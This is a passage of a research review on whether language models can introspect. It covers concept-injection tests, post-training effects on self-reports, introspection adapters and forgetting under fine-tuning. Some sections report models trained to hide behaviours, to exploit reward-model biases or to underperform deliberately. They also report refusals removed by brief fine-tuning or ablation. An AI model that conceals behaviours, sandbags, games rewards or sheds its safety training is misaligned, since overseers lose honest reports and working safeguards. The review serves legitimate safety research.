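Lindsey told the model beforehand that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so in some trials. The model detects nothing when the injection strength α is too low, and rambles about dust or writes garbled text when α is too high.

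The detection rate is the share of injection trials in which the model claims to notice something. The false positive rate is the share of control trials, with no injection, in which it makes the same claim. Net detection is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so it is zero for a model that makes the claim equally often with and without an injection. Identification, which means naming the injected concept, is weaker evidence than detection because adding the pattern for dust can make a model say "dust" whether or not it has registered a change.

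The detection rate would also rise if the injections made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. To check for this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

### Claude models with different post-training

The finished Claude models that Lindsey tested never falsely claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials. The pretrained models often did, and none had a positive net score. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic had built from the same pretrained models but trained to avoid refusing. Some of these often claimed to notice injections that had not happened. But the helpful-only versions of three older models, including Claude 3 Opus, claimed detection much more often with an injection than without one. Some of the older finished models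 had been reluctant to take part.

Post-training therefore affected both how often the models detected injections and how often they reported injections that had not happened. Because Lindsey compared finished models, his results do not show which stage of post-training was responsible.

### Preference training in Olmo

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested for this ability at successive stages of training. The pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a concept in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injection trials, so its claims didn't indicate whether a concept had been injected. The finished chat model made no false claims and detected 38.2% of injections, averaged over 500 concepts.

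Olmo 3.1 32B's developers have published a checkpoint after each training stage. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned checkpoints both had high false positive rates. After DPO, the false positive rate fell to about zero, while the model still detected some injections.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers gave the supervised checkpoint several kinds of further training, each with the same 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers. DPO rewards the model for raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one:

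margin = β × [ln(new / old probability of the better answer) − ln(new / old probability of the worse answer)]

The training penalty is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so it falls as the margin grows. The last column of the results table counts injection trials in which the model both claimed detection and named the concept.

| Training of the supervised checkpoint | Net detection | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
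| None | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points | 7.0% |
| DPO without the old probabilities | +12.8 points | 5.8% |
| DPO with better and worse randomly swapped | +0.6 points | 3.6% |
| DPO with better and worse always swapped | −21.8 points | 1.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers | −13.5 points | 4.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the worse answers | −16.2 points | 4.6% |

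To detect implanted concepts, the model had to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, not just see good ones. The subject of the answers mattered less, since pairs from any single area, such as coding or mathematics, produced at least some net detection. This improvement, though a side effect, is a counterexample to the idea that later training only damages self-knowledge.

The DPO result is fragile, however. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced net detection from 14.4 points to −0.3. Applying DPO to the pretrained Gemma model yielded at best 4.6 points, far below the finished model's 38.2. The supervised results are not clear evidence of damage either, because the starting checkpoint had no detection ability to lose and the drop from −11.5 to −13.5 is within the margin of error.

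Preference training does not help with every kind of self-knowledge either. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) examined models trained to have quirks, using tools that translate activations into text. The resulting text mentioned the quirk less often for models trained with KTO, a preference method, than for those trained on supervised examples. The models may have had less access to these quirks, or the quirks may have left a weaker trace in the activations.

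### A better signal or a firmer "no"

Net detection can change even if the model's internal signal stays equally informative. Suppose a model claims detection whenever an internal score passes a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 without an injection and on 1 with one. The injection also garbles 10% of answers, which count as no detection. With a threshold of −2, the model claims detection in 98% of control trials and 90% of injection trials, so net detection is −8 points. With a threshold of +2, the figures are 2% and 14%, so net detection is +12 points.

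Fornasiere and colleagues found signs of such a shift when they disturbed the same Olmo checkpoints with noise and dropout. The pretrained model could tell which of two sentences they had disturbed, but it answered at chance when they showed it one sentence and asked whether anything had happened. After supervised fine-tuning, it said yes more often as the disturbance grew. DPO then made it say yes less often, both about disturbances and in response to questions it had no way of answering, such as whether an unseen coin had landed on heads. The researchers conclude that DPO raised the model's threshold for saying yes without making it less sensitive.

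Pretrained models can also report where an injection occurred. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed Olmo 3 32B's activations on one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one it was. Early in pretraining, a probe could identify the sentence from the activations 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when the injection was at the most favorable layer, but only 37.7% of the time when it was a few layers later.

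So preference training may have improved the model's use of a signal it already had, by teaching it to report an injection only when the signal is strong. This is still an improvement in self-knowledge, because a developer learns nothing from a model that constantly reports injections. But noise is not the same as a concept, and neither study directly tested whether DPO made Olmo more sensitive to injected concepts.

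### How a disturbance changes the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the path from injection to report in the finished Gemma model, which has 62 layers. The researchers split parts of the network's computation into separate features and looked for those that affected the answer. From layer 45 on, they found "gate" features that push the model toward saying no and are most active when nothing unusual has happened.

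Just after the injection, at around layer 38, many other features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, respond to the disturbance. Different concepts activate different carriers, but together the carriers switch off the same gates. This turns off the model's default "no", so it can report that it noticed something.

To test this account, the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to their no-injection values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the switched-off gate values into a run without an injection made the model claim detection up to 25.1% of the time. When the researchers disabled the carriers instead, activity in the main gate roughly doubled. No small group of carriers was essential, because hundreds of thousands each contribute a little.

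The main gate responded much less to injections in the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have developed the default answer of "no". The researchers compared only the pretrained Gemma model, the finished model, and a modified version of the finished model, so they cannot tell which stage of post-training was responsible.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, object that the features come from a separately trained approximation of the network, and that another language model had to judge the free-form answers. They avoided both problems by injecting a concept at one of ten positions and having the model name the position or answer "none". Three small models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best. They too found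 that detection and identification involved different parts of the network. One group of attention heads (units within the attention layers) influenced whether the model reported anything, and one or two later heads influenced which position it named.

If detection works this way, a later update could make the reports less accurate without changing the early signal. Weaker gates would produce false alarms, and stronger ones would make the model report no disturbance even when its earlier layers had detected one.

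### Reports that trained refusal suppresses

The finished Gemma model seems to deny some disturbances that it registers. Removing its refusal behavior raised its detection rate at a low injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false positives from 0 to 7.3%. The model detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Four other models also improved, though Olmo gained much less than Gemma. A random modification of the same size generally did not help.

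The likely reason is that chat models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse. The gates are a separate mechanism, since they still worked after the refusals were gone. Safety training and self-reports conflict here, which complicates the precedent. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, so it might make models report injections more often, with more false alarms, though the study did not test this.

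The researchers also tried other training on finished models. They used DPO to teach five models an emotional style of writing, with about 1,000 pairs of answers. The models claimed more detections, but their false positives rose sharply, so changing a model's tone can make a self-report that worked before unreliable. Training them to affirm inner states, by contrast, raised detection in most models and kept false positives near zero. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the same data instead, the models often claimed detection indiscriminately.

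In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a hidden signal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without changing its weights. They injected a concept during the first part of a conversation, stopped, and then asked the model about it. The model almost always said no, and the injection raised its probability of answering yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. The signal for "yes" appeared at about layer 48 of 64, peaked between layers 58 and 62, and faded sharply in the last two or three layers.

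When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without an injection. Filler text of the same length had little effect with that wording of the question. But in Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so it does not help every model.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports the same late fading in two much larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither study shows that refusal training caused the fading. A "yes" at an intermediate layer is also not necessarily an answer the model suppresses, because later layers may still be computing the answer.

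### Whether the models detect changes to themselves

A model could pass the test by detecting that something is odd, without distinguishing a change in its activations from a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models could not reliably tell the two cases apart even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers.

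Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. That is reasonable for trials where the text stays the same, since an outsider reading the conversation could not know about the injection. But a developer who wants to know what has changed inside a model needs to learn more than that something is unusual.

The models are much worse at identifying the injected concept than at detecting that there is one. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen3 235B reported detection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". With one injection setting, it also agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to accept strange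 suggestions explains only part of the effect.

That tendency may explain all of the apparent detection in some smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which trained small models to locate injections, first found that injections pushed Llama 3.1 8B toward "yes" just as strongly when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and found that their reports separated real interventions from sham ones no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5007). In the two models he probed, a classifier reading the activations was right 75% of the time for one and 95.8% for the other, so the activations contained information that the models did not report.

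Even in larger models, success depends on an artificial setting. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses to injections suggested introspection. Gemma made no errors on control trials numbered 1 to 10, but it reliably reported apples when one was called "Trial 30". In models that also process images, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found that showing a real picture suppressed correct reports and the models often described the injected concept as something they could see.

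In concept injection tests, the right answer after an injection is also always "yes", however much training has changed the model. A model could therefore keep passing the test through many updates while its descriptions of its own habits went out of date.

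## Whether trained introspection is as shallow as trained refusal

Refusals are easy to lose partly because safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. If training a model to describe itself also mainly changed the first few words, its self-reports might be just as easy to lose. Self-reports can be shallow in other ways too, but the finding about refusals concerns only this kind of shallowness.

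### Four meanings of "shallow"

| Meaning | How to test for it | Likely effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Training changed only the first words of the report | Compare token probabilities before and after training | A small shift in the opening could undo the report |
| Training changed the weights very little | Shrink the adapter until the ability disappears | Unclear, because a small change could be easy to overwrite or could survive untouched |
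| The report relies on cues in the input | Check whether a classifier that sees only the input does as well | The report stays the same when the model's states change |
| The state described does not cause the report | Change the state directly and see whether the report follows | The report and the state can drift apart |

The last two overlap, since a report based only on the input can't depend on a separate change to the model's state. But a report can also have the wrong cause inside the network if it relies on another signal that usually accompanies the state.

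### Reports that are one word long

Most introspection tests can't show whether training affects more than the first words of a report, because the reports are too short to have a later part. Bozoukov and colleagues asked models whether they preferred risk or safety and told them to answer in a single word. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer and usually trained the model only on the sentence number that came next.

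Once a model has written "I cannot", the rest of a refusal follows almost automatically. But in a longer report consisting of five unrelated numbers, getting the first one right doesn't help with the second. Supervised training pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives a low probability. A label already in the prompt might have a probability of 0.99 and get a push of only 0.01, while a digit the model can only guess has a probability of about 0.1 and gets a push of 0.9, wherever it comes in the report. Training on such reports should therefore change the model's output all the way through, though none of the experiments described here measured this.

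### Small changes to the weights

Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change that gives a model both a new behavior and the ability to describe it. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. They put one rank-1 adapter in a single layer and compared it with rank-32 adapters in every layer. They also tried adding one fixed vector to the activations. The training examples showed the behavior but never described it. The table shows how often the models described their behavior correctly.

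| Learned behavior | Rank-32 adapters, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | One added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking financial risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The researchers picked the best layer for each behavior, so the single-layer results somewhat overstate how well one layer works, but a tiny change was still nearly enough. That change probably contained only the behavior, while the rest of the model supplied the ability to describe it. A vector that pushes a model toward risky choices may also push it toward the word "risk" when someone asks what it prefers.

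If so, this kind of shallowness is less dangerous for self-reports than for refusals. Further training that erased the vector would remove both the behavior and the model's description of it, so the model's account of itself would still be correct. The danger arises when only the report or only the behavior depends on the small change.

Bozoukov and colleagues also conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. When they applied the vectors for risk to the coding questions, or the reverse, models gave the "self-aware" answer only 10% to 22% of the time. This is weak evidence because a model with the risk vector has no particular reason to start writing insecure code, and "secure" may have been the accurate answer. The result shows that the two behaviors have separate directions, but the model could still use one general ability to report both.

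A single adapter can affect many differently trained models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained one low-rank adapter to make all the copies describe what they had learned. They tested it on 56 other models whose makers had trained them not to reveal their hidden behaviors. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behavior correctly at least once.

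The adapter's reports were broad but not very reliable. One test model had learned to exploit dozens of biases in a reward model. It reported 16 of 52 behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported trying to score well with the reward model. In another test, two models that deliberately underperformed reported this or something similar in 33.0% of their responses with the adapter, but comparable models that did not underperform also made such claims in 15.8% of theirs.

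Shenoy and colleagues also trained adapters for Qwen3 models of different sizes. The share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% in the smallest model to 77.3% in a 14-billion-parameter model, while models of every size stayed below 10% without an adapter. This fits the view that the adapter mostly draws on abilities the model already has.

### Cues in the input

Some models pass introspection tests without needing to monitor their internal states. Singh and colleagues reexamined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. The researchers gave each description one of two labels, based on the model's own activations. After seeing labeled examples in its prompt, the model could predict the labels of new descriptions, apparently by monitoring its activations.

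Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, the vectors a network assigns to words before it processes them in context. The classifier matched or beat the model on labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations, so those labels could be predicted from the wording alone. They then derived labels from a direction unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. This result is less decisive, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples.

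They found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where a model had to predict how strongly it would favor a fact it knew or a false claim in its prompt. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the model. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% and 50% of the time on the two measures, while the model was right 48% and 42% of the time.

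These results show that accuracy alone can't rule out that trained introspection relies on such cues. They don't show that it does, because the models had learned from examples in a prompt and had no special training in introspection. Relying on them would matter after an update, because a report based on the wording of a question would stay the same even if the model now processed that question differently.

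### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, directly tested what causes trained reports. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to report the activation of a particular neuron (a single unit in the network) at a particular word. On new text, the reports correlated well with the true values. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was reading and checked whether the report changed to match.

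The reports often didn't follow the replaced values. They did so fairly well for neurons in early layers at words close to the question, with correlations of up to 0.86, but for late layers and earlier words the correlation was at chance level. The model had apparently learned to infer the neuron's usual value from other information, which the researchers call causal bypass. For example, if a neuron is active on words about food, a model can learn to report a high number for such words without reading the neuron. If later fine-tuning made that neuron respond to something else, the reports would still describe its old behavior.

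To prevent this, Tang and colleagues included replaced values in the training:

loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + β × (change in the model's other outputs)

Here, w sets the balance between the two kinds of example, and β limits side effects. After this training, reports followed replaced values much better, with the largest gains in the middle layers, and were more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But the model learned nothing about neurons or layers missing from its training, so its reports were still extremely narrow even though they had the right cause.

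The test may be too strict. Other parts of a network can compensate when one neuron changes, and the relevant information may be spread over many neurons. A report that stays the same when one neuron is altered could still depend on the state that neuron normally helps to represent.

### Reports of decision weights

The best evidence that self-reports can be more than surface imitation comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character scored an option by adding up five attributes:

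score = sum over attributes of (weight × value of the attribute)

The researchers drew the weights at random from −100 to 100, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 of the characters' choices without showing them the weights. Then they used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to report them.

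The researchers then trained the models on accurate reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. In another experiment, they trained the models on reports for all 100 and asked about 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their own assumptions. The table shows the correlation between reported and actual weights before and after this training.

| Reports about | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
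|---|---|---|
| Preferences learned from choices | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already assumed | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

The original models had not seen the choices, and the weights they reported barely correlated with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01). Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but note that an outsider could also estimate the weights from enough of the model's choices.

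The gain on preferences that the models already assumed is impressive generalization but weaker evidence of introspection. A model's assumptions about which cereal a fictional character would choose come largely from common sense, so another model might guess similar weights. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. Fine-tuning on the choices may have taught the models facts about their preferences, which the models later recalled without examining how they decide.

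*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* used the same kind of task to look for the cause of accurate reports. Qwen3-32B learned to make the right choices well before it could describe them. The researchers compared an early checkpoint that gave poor reports with a later one that gave accurate reports. They removed the adapter's layers one after another and recorded where the model's choices and reports changed. These changes occurred five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint, so the information about preferences seems to have moved toward the input.

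They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference in layers early enough for the layers that produce reports to use it. To test this, they trained the smaller Qwen3-14B on the same choices. It couldn't report its preferences when they trained all 40 layers, but its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only the later layers left the correlation between reports and choices near zero or negative, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer weights.

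The researchers also estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports. In 32 models with accurate reports, the two patterns of contribution had an average cosine similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in 32 matched models with inaccurate reports. This suggests that choices and accurate reports partly share a cause. But the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't be used to confirm that any one model's reports are accurate.

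If the location of a preference matters this much, self-reports may depend more on which layers later training changes than on how deep the introspection training went. An update that changes behavior mainly through the last layers could leave the model describing its old preferences. Tang and colleagues' models were also worst at reporting late-layer signals.

### Locating an injected concept

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences researchers had disturbed by injecting a concept. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. The 3-billion and 8-billion models improved less, from 14.4% to 34.7% and from 16.8% to 28.3%. These averages cover many injection layers and strengths, and both larger models had already reached 100% at their best settings.

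The paper also reports that the skill transferred to a second task, choosing which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The small model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but chance is 50%. At its best setting, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some of the skill did transfer, but an average so close to chance doesn't show a general ability to compare injection strengths.

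Locating a disturbance may also require little access to a network's workings. Rubin and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the disturbed sentence from the activations of an untrained network 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. In other untrained networks, traces of a strong disturbance were still detectable 256 tokens after the list of sentences ended. The network's structure carries the information forward without training, so a model may only need to learn to turn it into a sentence number.

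What a model learns depends on how varied its training is. The small Llama model reached only 28.2% when the researchers always injected concepts at the same layer, and 14.9% when they injected random noise at varying layers.

### Narrow skills and fragile skills

These experiments mostly measure how broad an ability is, which is separate from how well it survives further training. Trained refusal covers many kinds of dangerous request, yet harmless fine-tuning can weaken it within ten steps. The ability to report one neuron's activation is very narrow, but a model might keep it through years of updates.

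The evidence that introspective abilities are narrow is fairly strong. As discussed earlier, training on single answers doesn't improve reports of general tendencies. *Me, Myself, and π* also found that models that did well on one introspection task often did poorly on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B was the best of ten models at predicting a particular word of its own answer, but not at working out which version of a question had produced a given answer. Lindsey found that two introspective abilities in Claude were most sensitive to injections at different layers, so they probably rely on different mechanisms, and further training could damage one without damaging the other.

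There is far less evidence about whether trained introspection survives later, unrelated training. Plunkett and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* all tested their models right after the introspection training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Qwen3-32B's reports matched its choices moderately well before fine-tuning, probably because both followed common sense. The match collapsed early in training and recovered only later. But this training deliberately replaced the preferences that the reports described, so it doesn't show what unrelated training would do.

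Shenoy and colleagues' adapter worked on models with kinds of fine-tuning it hadn't been trained on, but they attached it after the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning couldn't overwrite it. Models also reported recent changes more often than old ones. They described a hidden behavior in 22% to 26% of responses when they had acquired it after the adapter's training, but in only 8% to 10% when it was already present in the model used to train the adapter. Under continual learning, a developer who retrained the adapter after each update might therefore get fewer reports of behaviors from earlier updates.

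### A proposed comparison with refusals

In a proposed experiment, researchers would take one chat model with trained refusals and teach it to report its decision weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did. They would first measure how much each kind of training had changed the model's probabilities at every token, using the same divergence measure that revealed shallow alignment. In the self-reports, they should separate the numbers from the surrounding labels, because the labels are predictable and would make the self-report training look shallower than it is.

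They would then fine-tune the model on harmless data, such as summaries of conversations, and test both abilities after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 steps and so on. Refusal rates and correlations are on different scales, so for each ability they could calculate how much of its original gain remains:

share kept = (score now − score before its training) / (score right after its training − score before its training)

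If report training raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.74 and harmless fine-tuning lowers it to 0.62, the model keeps half of the gain. It also keeps half if safety training raises refusals from 10% to 98% and fine-tuning lowers them to 54%. The ability that falls to half of its gain in fewer fine-tuning steps would be the more fragile one. The researchers would also need to re-estimate the model's decision weights at every test.

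The order of training could affect the result, because the model might lose whichever ability it learned last. The researchers should train some models on refusals first and others on self-reports first. They should also avoid using detection of injected thoughts as the self-report task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing refusals makes models report more injections, so harmless fine-tuning could appear to improve introspection just by weakening refusals.

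Repeating the experiment with a gradual warm-up of the learning rate would help identify the cause. Warm-up prevented most of the damage to refusals in Llama 2, apparently by protecting the first words of the answer. If it protected refusals but not self-reports, the two abilities would be failing for different reasons, even if they disappeared equally fast without warm-up.

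## Whether self-knowledge is penalized, overwritten or hidden

An update can make a model's self-reports less accurate in three ways. The reward can favor inaccurate reports, unrelated training can overwrite the ability to give accurate ones, or the ability can survive but stop affecting what the model writes. Overconfidence is a precedent mainly for the first, and weakened refusals are a precedent mainly for the third.

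### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Speed of loss | Dependence on the reward | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized | Continues while the reward applies | A different reward stops or reverses it | Retraining works, but the loss returns under the same reward |
| Overwritten | Usually gradual, as small changes accumulate | Only through how much the training changes the model | Takes about as many examples as learning the ability did |
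| Hidden | Can be sudden | None | A few examples or a new wording restore the ability, even for cases outside the retraining |

Speed is the weakest of these clues, because a high learning rate can make an ability disappear suddenly, whatever the cause. Recovery is more informative if researchers also measure how quickly a model that never had the ability learns it. The causes can also combine. If training rewards a model for denying something it can still detect, for example, the ability is both penalized and hidden.

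### Overwriting and the shift in a model's answers

How much a model forgets seems to depend more on how much its answers change than on how much its weights change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, some with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and others with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. At similar scores on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier skills, while the supervised models lost many of them.

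The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method they used. The best predictor was the KL divergence, the measure that revealed shallow alignment. Here they calculated it on prompts from the new task and weighted it by the original model's probabilities, so it is large when the fine-tuned model rarely gives answers that the original often gave. They tested it most thoroughly on a small network that classified images of digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones, then measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change explained 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

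Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it scores answers the model already gives and makes the good ones more likely, while SFT pulls the model toward answers from another source. Suppose a model gives one acceptable answer to a question 60% of the time, another acceptable answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 30% of the time. If reinforcement learning cuts wrong answers to 1% and keeps the ratio between the two acceptable answers the same, the new probabilities are about 85%, 14% and 1%, a divergence of 0.78. SFT on examples that always use the rarer acceptable answer might lead to 1%, 98% and 1%, a divergence of 3.25. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the SFT model has moved much further from the original.

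Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, a simple form of reinforcement learning that never penalized wrong answers preserved old skills as well as GRPO did, while a method that penalized wrong answers but trained on outside data caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the second, the researchers used SFT to train the small network on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, and it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

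Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. Training it with GRPO raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering its performance on the other tasks. However, they found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation across their runs was 0.52, so divergence explained about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

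That figure probably understates the link, because it pools tasks whose divergences differ greatly in size, reaching 1,255 on an arithmetic puzzle but 48 on MMLU. Within each of the three tasks, the published figures give correlations of about 0.75 to 0.90, though from only six runs per task. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. When Chen and colleagues compared only the two kinds of SFT, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. For a small Llama model trained on MMLU, the run with a divergence of 48 lost 29 points on other tasks, while the run with a divergence of 39 lost 35.

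Neither study tested what models say about themselves. Even without forgetting, a large divergence would be a problem for self-reports, because a model whose answers have changed a lot needs new ones. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers should reduce both the forgetting and the number of self-reports that go out of date. But it does not prevent damage that the reward reinforces. GRPO, which preserved old skills in these experiments, also raised the confidence of Ma and colleagues' model above 98%.

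### Forgetting that brief retraining reverses

A model can appear to forget almost everything while losing very little. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

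To test whether the model still had the old facts, the researchers took copies saved at different points in this training, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining didn't include the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost them could not have relearned them. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%. The final copy recovered to 96%, although the model had scored about 20% without retraining.

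Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, and they found something similar with refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that described it as an obedient agent cut its refusal rate on a safety test from 100% to zero, and fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that an ability survived, because refusals are so alike that a few examples might teach the habit from scratch, whereas examples can't teach a model the birthdays of people they don't mention.

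Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can disappear and return. They trained a network on two groups of invented people, A and B, drawing each group's hometowns, employers and other details from separate lists. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from B's lists. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned anyone in A.

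Their explanation uses the same picture of memory as Kaplan and colleagues', in which learning one fact disturbs another if their keys overlap. Questions about hometowns are all alike, so their keys have a common part. If α is the share of each key that is common, learning the new facts moves the activations for every old fact in nearly the same way:

movement of each old fact ≈ −α × (average error gradient on the new facts)

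The new answers all come from B's lists, so this movement favors B's answers over A's for every question. The facts about A remain as distinct from one another as before, but the model no longer gives them as answers.

The recovery comes from normalization, a step in which the network rescales its activations to a standard size. As the common shift grows, rescaling shrinks the part of the activations that distinguishes one fact from another. This does no harm while the model is still getting the new facts wrong, but becomes an obstacle once the model has learned them. Further training then reduces the shift, and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

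When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the network's answer scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, recall of old facts recovered without intervention when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people, but kept falling when the new facts were about real products and their makers. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. The same training can therefore hide facts quickly while overwriting them more slowly.

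### Testing for hidden self-knowledge

Zheng and colleagues' test would have to be adapted for self-reports, because a model's tendencies, unlike birthdays, may change. Researchers could retrain an updated model on accurate reports of half its tendencies, then ask about the rest. If its answers matched its current behavior, it would still have access to its tendencies. If they matched its old behavior, it would have kept only a record of its old ones.

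There is already evidence that ordinary questions can fail to reveal an introspective ability. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their Qwen model directly whether they had injected a concept, its accuracy was 50.1%, about chance. Accuracy rose to 68% when they asked more vaguely whether any concept seemed particularly salient, and to 84% when they also added meaningless filler text. The weights were the same in every test, so the model must already have had the ability.

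*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reached a similar conclusion by training a single vector and adding it to Gemma's activations. The vector raised detection of concepts outside its training by 75 percentage points, without false positives. Such a small addition probably draws on an ability the model already has. Both experiments show that a low score doesn't prove the ability is missing, though neither shows that an update had hidden it.

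### Training models to deny inner states

Training can also push a model toward a particular answer about itself, regardless of its internal states. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) argues that developers do this when they train models to deny having preferences or experiences. The study covers 115 models and 4,595 conversations. Each model named a creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, responded to a prompt, and then described what its thinking had been like.

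The models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences in 18.0%. The rates varied widely by developer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models made both denials 82% to 95% of the time, while Meta's Llama models almost never made either. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 denied having preferences 5% of the time but denied having experiences 85% of the time.

These figures don't show whether the denials are true. There is no accepted test of whether a language model has experiences, and DeTure measured the consistency of models' statements, not their accuracy. A model can say it enjoys nothing and still name a prompt when asked, without contradicting itself. The study also inferred the models' training from their answers, mainly from similarities between models from the same developer, without examining any training data.

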